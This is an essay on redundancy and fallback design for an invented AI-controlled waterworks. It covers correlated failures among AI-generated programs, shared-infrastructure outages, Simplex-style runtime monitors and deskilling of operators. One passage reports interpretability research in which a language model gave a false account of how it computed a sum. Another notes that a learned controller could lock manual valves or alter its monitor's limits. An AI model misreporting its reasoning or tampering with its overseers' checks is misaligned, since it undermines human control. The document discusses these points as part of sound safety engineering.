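AI has made extra versions of a program very easy to produce. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

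In a million further tests, 27 of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs shared a mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle that could contain three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large if the points lie almost in a line. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

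Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting was very good at removing the effect of one program that had failed 10,469 times by itself, but it did not help when two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake. Nearly all the groups that failed did so close to the maximum of 419 times, with an average of 416.

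This result comes from one small task, with a single program from each combination of tool, model and language. It is still good evidence that voting can be worthwhile even when the versions' failures are not independent, at least when the versions cost almost nothing to produce.

### Whether mixing models helps

A larger study from July 2026 is less encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve AI models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test. Voting among three solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently.

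Mixing models helped most. Groups of three from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for mixed groups. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Failures coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, and extreme conditions are when a backup is most useful. With one pair of weak models, voting among five made the results worse.

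The best single model reached 98%, and no mixture beat it. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest model by itself before paying for several. They left out the largest models, partly because of cost, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

Their advice works only if the buyer can tell which version is best. All 48 programs in the missile experiment had passed 200 tests, but those tests could not distinguish the 27 that never failed from those with the geometry mistake, which caused a failure about once in 2,400 cases. Voting partly protects a buyer against unknowingly relying on a bad version.

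Knowing in advance which models are likely to fail together would help in choosing backups. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together. The more patterns two texts share, the more space the program saves. They then corrected for differences that came only from how often each character appeared.

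Pairs of models whose texts shared fewer patterns also gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Agreement beyond chance was 48% lower in the least similar group of pairs than in the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict how often models shared wrong answers. But the correlation between differences in textual patterns and shared wrong answers was only about −0.2 after allowing for ability and meaning, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou's measure could help shortlist backup models, but it is much too weak to show that a particular pair is safe. Nobody has shown that it works for dosing controllers.

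### Three AI suppliers down on one morning

Two quite different programs can still stop together if they run in the same building. On 3 September 2026, three large AI suppliers had overlapping outages. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that each of these services goes down fairly often, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

Anthropic reported errors in its Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Grok, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), failed at about 6:30 and stayed down for three and a half hours. ChatGPT failed at about 7:43. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed by 8:17, though more errors followed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem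 that ended by 9:16, and that SpaceXAI cited an outage at its Memphis computing centre.

Claude's and Grok's problems may have had a common cause. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 AI chips, from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. SpaceXAI apologised for the outage to its "compute partners" without naming them, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether its trouble was related. A customer who used Grok as a backup for Claude could easily have missed that the two shared a site.

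OpenAI's failure looks more like a coincidence, since it began over an hour later and had its own explanation. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three shared a hidden dependence. How plausible a coincidence is depends a lot on how often each service fails. If each independently had an outage on one day in ten, all three would have one on the same day about once every three years. At one day in 50, that would happen about once every 340 years.

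Whatever the cause, the three brands were not three independent supplies that morning. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor, a coding tool that can use several companies' models, also had problems and blamed them on Grok and Claude. Google's Gemini had a smaller disruption, so a customer who could switch to it might have kept working. But if thousands of customers choose the same backup, it may not have enough capacity for them all, so a buyer should ask whether the supplier will reserve some.

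### Choosing what the backup should not share

A backup protects only against causes of failure that it doesn't share with the original. For the invented waterworks, the main choices are:

| Backup | Example | Protects against | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | A second computer with the same controller | Broken hardware | Both copies have the same faults | Lowest, mostly equipment |
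| Another supplier | A different company's learned controller | Bankruptcy, withdrawal, a bad update | Suppliers may share a data centre, and the controllers may find the same water hard | A second contract, installation and training |
| Another method | Fixed dosing rules that an engineer wrote | Many mistakes peculiar to learned controllers | A bad sensor can mislead both | Less efficient doses, and regular upkeep |
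| Another physical principle | Ultraviolet lamps that can kill germs if chlorine fails | Loss of a chemical or of the equipment that doses it | Floods and power cuts can stop both | Usually highest, because it needs construction |

A backup copy is more useful if it runs last month's version of the software, because a bad update then can't stop both copies at once. However, the older version may lack a security fix, and it still has every long-standing fault. Keeping copies in different buildings protects against fire, but distance doesn't always help. For example, Abbott's second production line for ritonavir soon had the same unwanted crystals as the first.

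Changing supplier is the best protection against withdrawal, provided the waterworks prepares beforehand. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Johnny Yu points out that logins and the state of an existing conversation don't simply transfer from one AI model to another. A replacement dosing controller would have similar problems with passwords, settings and recent sensor readings. The waterworks' contract should also require the supplier to say which data centres it uses and to give notice before that changes.

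A copy or a second supplier doesn't help much if the written requirements are wrong. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. Every fault that later tests found came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Similarly, if a waterworks specifies the wrong chlorine target, even three well-built controllers will all maintain the wrong level. Some of Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so shutdown doesn't depend on a single program or a single mechanism.

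A backup that works on a different physical principle is worth its high cost mostly where one event could disable everything else. The only emergency diesel generator still working after the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. A different kind of backup can also have weaknesses that the main system lacks. Unlike chlorine, ultraviolet lamps for disinfecting water need electricity, work poorly in cloudy water and leave nothing in the pipes to stop germs from growing later.

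The waterworks must also decide what happens when two controllers disagree. An aircraft in flight needs an answer at once, which favours a vote among three controllers or a pair that hands over to another pair. Where stopping is safe, two controllers are enough, and the plant stops when they disagree. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 90% chance of being free of faults, such a pair has a 99% chance of being safe, compared with 97% for a vote among three. The waterworks can use a pair because its 18 hours of stored water allow it to stop safely. But if each controller is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, as in the earlier example, the two will disagree about once every six days, so operators need a quick way to check which one is right.

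### Measuring joint failure before relying on it

Bishop uses a dependency factor to compare how often two systems really fail together with how often they would if they were independent:

D = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

D is 1 when the two controllers fail independently, and 100 in the example where 1% of situations are hard. To estimate D, engineers should run both controllers on the same records and judge each dose separately. Suppose that on 1,000 difficult days, the main controller gets 40 wrong and the backup gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 40 × 50 ÷ 1,000, or two, days. If both are actually wrong on 20 days, D is 10.

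The overlap also shows that the backup, though wrong on only 5% of all days, is wrong on half of the days when the main controller fails. Those are the only days it is needed, so the 5% figure a supplier might quote doesn't measure how reliable it is as a backup.

A good main controller provides few failures to learn from. Even if the backup handled all 40 of those days correctly, engineers could only conclude from the rule of three that it fails in less than about 7.5% of such cases. They can simulate more hard cases, such as water that is both very muddy and very cold, and should report those results separately from results on ordinary days.

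Replaying old records doesn't test for shared buildings, power or networks, so the waterworks should also ask both suppliers for the dates and times of past outages. Independent outages rarely overlap for long, so even one overlap of several hours is a good reason to ask what the suppliers share, though it could be bad luck.

### When a backup causes failures

Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because every extra part can also fail. The switch between the main system and the backup is a particular worry, because both depend on it. Suppose the main controller stops 20 times in a century and a backup takes over in 18 of those cases, leaving 2 stoppages. If the automatic switch itself stops the dosing another 25 times in that century, the waterworks has 27 stoppages with the backup, compared with 20 without it.

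Two correct systems can also produce a wrong result when their outputs are combined. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where a signalling program may stop either train and let the other pass. If two programs stop different trains and a voting system settles each signal separately, it could let both trains through. At the waterworks, one controller might use a lot of coagulant and little acid, and the other the reverse. Mixing their settings could produce a treatment that neither controller would have used, so the plant should always take a complete set of settings from one controller.

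More parts also mean more alarms, updates and passwords, which leaves staff less time to learn each system. The waterworks can avoid some of this by leaving out the automatic switch, which a power grid can rarely do. The waterworks has 18 hours of water in its tanks, so an operator has time to notice that the controller has stopped, check the backup's proposed dose against a water sample, and turn a switch by hand.

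## Keeping a simpler system that people understand

An operator can check a backup controller's dose only if they know roughly what a sensible dose is. This is much easier if the backup is a one-page table than if it is a second neural network. A table will usually perform worse than the main controller, but it can still protect the supply if it takes over early enough.

### The Simplex architecture

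The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, the design switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. The complex controller runs the plant for as long as the simple one could still return it to a safe state.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program runs first, but it may only rearrange items, not add or delete them. A short, proven check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

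Physical plants are harder, because there is often no quick way to check whether a command is right. Sha's method instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

This requires engineers to work out a safe region. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car that is two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. The safe region therefore has to exclude every state in which a crash has become unavoidable, as well as the crash itself. If the brakes can slow the car by a metres per second every second, and the wall is d metres away, the highest safe speed is:

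v = √(2ad)

With 100 metres to go, the highest safe speed is 40 metres per second with good brakes (a = 8) but only 20 on ice (a = 2). A weaker backup therefore makes the safe region smaller, so the main controller has to stay further from danger.

A monitor repeatedly compares the state of the plant with the edge of the safe region, and a switching rule hands control to the simpler system when the plant gets too close to that edge. The switch has to be triggered early because measuring and switching take time. For example, a vehicle moving at 40 metres per second travels 20 metres during a half-second delay. If it needs 100 metres to brake, the switch must be triggered at least 120 metres from the wall.

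Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the main controller changes, which is a big advantage if a supplier sends a retrained network every month. But faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple parts, and the simple controller must always run on time.

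### Results from fighter jets and a chemical plant

The best-tested system of a similar design protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover at that moment, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

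The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The "complex controller" here is a human, so the record is evidence that a simple, late intervention can work, but not that it works when the controller is a neural network.

Getting pilots to leave the automatic recovery system on was a large part of the problem. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers used the results to delay the automatic recovery until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Waterworks operators will likewise bypass a monitor that stops the plant every week.

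A Japanese chemical plant provides a closer comparison with the waterworks. At ENEOS Materials, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. When the plant introduced a learned controller from Yokogawa, operators first spent six months reviewing its suggestions and entering by hand the ones they accepted. The controller took over in January 2022 and ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control. It has now run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, the older alarms and automatic cut-outs still work, and operators can return to conventional control.

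Yokogawa sponsored that article, and it describes no emergency in which the older system had to take over. So it is good evidence that a learned controller can work well inside simple limits, but weak evidence that the fallback would work. By the rule of three, four years without a failure can't rule out an average of one failure every 16 months.

Engineers still consider the basic design sound for newer AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its plan for learned controllers on Simplex switching. *GURU* (2026) applies the design to teams of AI agents, and notes that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

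### Running the waterworks from a table

The invented waterworks could use a printed table as its simple controller. Operators measure how muddy the river is, look up the dose of coagulant and set it by hand:

| River muddiness (turbidity units) | Coagulant (grams per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 20 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 55 |
| Over 200 | None: close the intake and use the stored water |

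The chlorine dose is fixed, and hard limits stop the plant if the water leaving it is too cloudy or has too little chlorine.

In this degraded mode the waterworks produces 70,000 cubic metres a day, 70% of normal. The slower flow makes up for imprecise dosing because water spends 43% longer in each treatment basin, which gives dirt more time to settle. Disinfection depends roughly on chlorine concentration multiplied by contact time, so even with 30% less chlorine, germs would get the same exposure as usual.

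If people kept using 100,000 cubic metres a day, full tanks would cover the shortfall for two and a half days. If they cut their use to 140 litres each a day, the waterworks could keep running this way for as long as it had chemicals and staff.

Some real waterworks have had a fallback like this and may still have one. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how K-water, South Korea's state water company, set up AI operation at 43 treatment plants. Operators previously set chemical doses using laboratory tests and a reference table. They took over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river, while the AI updates its predictions every one to five minutes. But the pilot project cut chemical use by only 4%, so going back to the table for a week would not increase chemical use much.

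The waterworks must switch earlier if its operators take longer to start. Suppose they need 12 hours, during which the plant produces nothing, and the town takes a day to cut its use. The tanks lose 50,000 cubic metres in the first 12 hours and 15,000 in the next 12. They must therefore hold at least 65,000 cubic metres, or 87% of their capacity, at the moment of the switch. If the operators can start within two hours, about 36,000 is enough.

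Problems with water quality need a much faster response. Suppose that water entering the tanks must contain at least 1 gram of chlorine per cubic metre, and that the level could fall by 0.05 grams a minute if dosing stopped. The sensor takes five minutes to register a change and the outlet valve takes three minutes to close, so the level could drop by 0.4 grams in that time. An automatic device should therefore start closing the valve when the sensor reads 1.4 grams. The stored water then gives the operators time to set up the table.

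The managers have to know these limits, delays and worst rates of change in advance, along with the range of river conditions the table can handle. They don't need to know how the learned controller works inside, but they have to make sure it can't lock the manual valves or change the monitor's limits.

They should also decide when the learned controller gets control back. Some systems return control as soon as the readings look safe, which can make a plant switch back and forth between two controllers. The waterworks can wait until an operator has found out what went wrong.

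### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the muddiness sensor sticks at 8 units while the river rises to 150. The learned controller adds too little coagulant. If the operators switch to the table but use the same reading, they add 20 grams when the water needs 55. A monitor that relies on this sensor won't signal that a switch is needed.

Auto GCAS partly addresses this problem by not starting a recovery if a system it relies on has failed, because with faulty orientation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But a stuck sensor may not look like a failed one, since 8 is a normal reading. The operators should therefore use hand samples for the table, and the monitor, like the chlorine alarm, needs its own sensors. K-water's laboratory tests were slow, but they were separate from the online instruments.

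### Using a model that people can read

The waterworks might not need a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A second model built to explain the first can be wrong about it. If their outputs match 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are.

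Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age, sex and number of past offences. The list did about as well on data from Florida as COMPAS, an opaque commercial program used by American courts. She argues that simple rules often do as well as opaque programs when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful measurements.

Readable models also make mistakes easier to find. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues built one that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia about as accurately as the opaque models they compared it with. It treated asthma as lowering the risk, because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. Doctors could see this error and correct it before it led anyone to send patients with asthma home.

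Opaque neural networks still have a large advantage with raw images, sound and text. A waterworks that uses a camera to watch dirt clump together would probably want one to interpret the images. But the network could produce a single number, such as the average clump size, which an operator could check by eye. A readable rule could then use that number to set the chemical dose.

Water treatment otherwise looks like a good fit for Rudin's argument, since most of the inputs are measurements such as temperature, acidity and flow. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a useful compromise for chemical plants, in which a learning program adjusts the numbers in a recipe that engineers wrote but leaves its structure alone. This takes much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and keeps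 to safety limits better. The waterworks could improve its dosing table in the same way. I expect this would provide much of the benefit of a black box, though only a trial on the actual river could confirm that.

### Looking inside a trained network

If a waterworks already depends on a neural network, researchers can try to work out how it computes its results. They have sometimes succeeded completely with tiny networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that one small network, trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, had learned to do it with trigonometry.

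Large networks are much harder to understand. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of their language models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

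This work can find particular faults and show that a model's own explanation is false, but as far as public research shows in late 2026, it can't produce anything like a repair manual for a large network. A dosing controller with 76,000 weights is a more promising subject, but it still has 40 inputs. Testing every combination of just ten values for each input would take 10⁴⁰ tests, so plotting the controller's behaviour can reveal oddities but can't rule them out.

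### Proofs about programs and proofs about plants

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used mathematical proof to check experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. They proved that some networks always gave acceptable advice under stated conditions, and found inputs for which others gave unacceptable advice. For the waterworks, a similar proof might show that the controller never doses less than 30 grams of coagulant when the muddiness reading is above 50. That would be very useful, but it would not show whether 30 grams is enough.

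*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that proves the AI meets that definition within the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a related programme, Safeguarded AI, whose possible uses include power grids.

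Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong proofs about the physical world would need much more detailed models and data than people can get. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a model may include uncertainty and needs to cover only what matters for one task. Dickson seems right about threats such as engineered pandemics, but the supporters' argument is stronger when applied to a chlorine tank.

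*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a safety system on a modified F-16. The system gradually blended the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly. It passed all 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. But the force on the aircraft slightly exceeded the 4 g limit, even though every command had stayed within it. This overshoot could not happen in the simplified mathematical model, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way.

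The engineers can measure the size of that error, so a safety margin would fix it. Leaving something out of the model is worse. Suppose the waterworks uses a model of the river without ammonia to prove that chlorine never falls below the minimum. If fertiliser washes into the river, the ammonia reacts with the chlorine and weakens it. The proof is still valid for the model, but it no longer applies to the actual water.

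AI is reducing the work that proofs require. Verifying seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines, took researchers about 20 person-years. Machine-checked mathematics advanced quickly in 2026, and AI can now write long proofs that a checking program confirms step by step. People don't have to read those proofs, but they still have to read what each one assumes and claims, which for a monitor might fit on a page.

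So the hope is reasonable for the monitor, the switch and the program that looks up doses, and waterworks should act on it. It is much less reasonable for the river, because although AI may help engineers think of things their model omits, such as ammonia, somebody still has to sample the water. AI can also document old software cheaply, but it can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

### Choosing the simpler system

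A good test is whether the people on duty could explain, repair and restart the simpler system without the supplier of the complex one. For example, an operator should be able to explain why the dosing table gives a higher dose for muddier water and when the table stops applying. Repairs might include replacing a dosing pump or correcting a wrong entry in the table. Operators must also be able to restart the system from a complete stop without the supplier's password, licence server or remote connection.

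Some backups are no easier to understand than the system they back up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller can be a black box if a monitor checks its plans before they are used. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s under this design, despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. This is a good way to avoid a crash in the next few seconds, but if both networks stopped working at a waterworks, the staff would be no better able to repair the backup than the main one.

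An interpretable model passes if it runs on the waterworks' own computer and the staff can change it. A proof that a controller was safe doesn't pass by itself, because it doesn't help anyone rebuild the controller. The printed table passes easily if every shift has enough trained operators.

Some balancing on a power grid has to happen within milliseconds, which leaves no time for someone to read a table. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) accepts fully automatic control for this balancing, with safeguards built in. The simple fallback has to be automatic too, such as a relay that disconnects part of the network when the frequency drops too far. The test then applies to the crew who must find out why the relay tripped and reconnect the customers.

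## Keeping people able to take over

The printed dosing table at the invented waterworks helps only if there are enough trained operators to use it. Running the plant by hand takes six on every shift, because people have to sample the river, set the doses and pumps, and test the treated water around the clock. Two per shift are enough while the controller works. A waterworks that employs only two per shift saves money every year, but it will have too few operators to run the plant by hand when the controller fails.

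### What a takeover requires

People can take over from a failed system only if there are enough of them, their skills are current, and they have time, authority to act, and information that doesn't come from that system.

Suppose the waterworks employs five crews of two, and the controller fails at 3 a.m. The pair on duty need four more people. If each of their eight colleagues has an even chance of answering the phone and arriving within two hours, there is a 36% chance that fewer than four will arrive in time. With 20 people to call, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Both figures assume that people fail to arrive for unrelated reasons, and would be much too low if a flooded road or a flu outbreak kept many of them away at once.

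The operators' need for independent information is easy to overlook because the control-room screens seem separate from the controller. If both run on the same computer, the screens may go blank when the controller stops. The screens may also repeat the mistakes of a controller that is still running. The operators need gauges wired straight to the sensors and kits for testing water by hand.

Night-shift operators need both the authority and the password to switch off the controller. An operator who has to wake a director first may lose an hour, and one who expects a reprimand for a false alarm may wait until morning. A written rule can give operators this authority in advance, for example by letting any of them switch to the table if two hand samples in a row show too little chlorine.

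The tanks hold 18 hours of supply, so a crew that needs 12 hours to start has six to spare. Skill is harder to check, because while the controller runs the plant, an operator's work doesn't show whether they still know how to run it themselves.

### Practice disappears and the hard cases remain

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to weaken the skills it relies on in an emergency. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. At that point the plant is probably behaving oddly, so taking over requires more skill than usual, but automation has left the operator with less practice.

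She gave the example of a process plant, where an experienced operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too hard and makes the output swing around the target. After years of only watching, a formerly good operator may do the same. They also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own last correction.

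Knowledge of the plant fades too. People build it by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubted that they would retain much from classroom teaching without practice. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who was asleep an hour ago lacks that feel and will at first have to act on very little information.

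Watching a system doesn't prepare people to take over as well as running it does. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a coagulant pump at the waterworks is slowly wearing out. The controller keeps increasing the pump's speed, and the treated water stays clear until the pump reaches full speed. Operators notice the problem only then, and they take over a plant with a failing pump and no spare capacity. Displaying the pump's speed alongside the water's clarity would show the trend weeks earlier. Bainbridge's general rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

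She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that is impossible, they need a simulator. A fairly crude one is enough to teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has imagined, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems. She noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

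Bainbridge wrote about computers that followed rules engineers had specified. Even with those, she thought a person could not check the computer's decisions as fast as it made them, and she advised having it decide in a way the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. A learned controller's decisions are harder to follow because it has no written rules.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it gives no rate at which people lose their skill. But she saw that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisited her list with case studies from three critical fields and found that the technology had improved but the ironies remained.

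### What people lose in a quarter of an hour

Experiments with AI assistants have begun to measure this problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that had been given the answers. This group then lost the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

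The experiment's design probably caused part of that gap. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the group working alone, while the chatbot helped similar people in the other group meet the cutoff. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before giving any help and excluded people based on that test, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the result was 76% against 89%.

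The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They made up 61% of the chatbot group in the second experiment and later solved 65% of problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as those who never had a chatbot. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so Liu and colleagues can't say that asking for answers caused the whole difference. People who had the chatbot and ignored it solved the most, 89%, which suggests that differences between the people themselves mattered a lot.

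Professionals show a similar pattern when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience, write two short programs using a Python library none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on finding and diagnosing errors, which is most of what a person must do when taking over. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the result.

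Engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65%, and the four who let it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and again the engineers chose how to use the assistant.

Wu, Belem and colleagues found a weaker effect in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). They gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. Between the first and last stages, people with no help available improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, and people offered help for the smallest deduction improved by 1.32. That difference could easily be chance, and final accuracy was the same in all groups. Time spent thinking alone predicted improvement, but the number of requests for help didn't.

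The researchers also found that people's scores with help overstated how well they would do without it. So a waterworks manager can't judge how well operators could dose by hand from how well the plant runs with the controller on.

All three studies tested people within minutes, on tasks where failure had little or no consequence for them. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, and the other two studies took roughly an hour. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes between using a skill people already have and forming a new one, and these experiments are mainly about forming one. They are fairly good evidence about a trainee who joins the waterworks after the controller is installed, but weak evidence about an operator who has 20 years of experience dosing by hand.

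### Experienced doctors in Poland, Japan and Norway

Colonoscopy offers better evidence about experienced people. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics track the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so researchers can see whether this share changes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

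That fall would be alarming if AI caused it, but a lot else changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may have hurried as a result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long they spent looking. She also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the statistical adjustments.

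Even with the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without help before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why doctors with AI did no better than they used to do alone. Different patients or a faster pace would explain both this fall and the one in their unaided work.

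Three months is also very little time to lose a skill used for decades. A change in attention seems more likely, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved around the image less when the AI was on. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reasonably shift their effort to other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the unaided skill. They recommended scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that only better trials could show whether the effect is real.

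A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such loss. It followed one hospital for three years after AI was put in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 examinations, matched so that patients in the two kinds of room were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates got better, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

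An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as reassuring, while noting that the study covered a single hospital, left out beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. (It also says the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 were veterans.)

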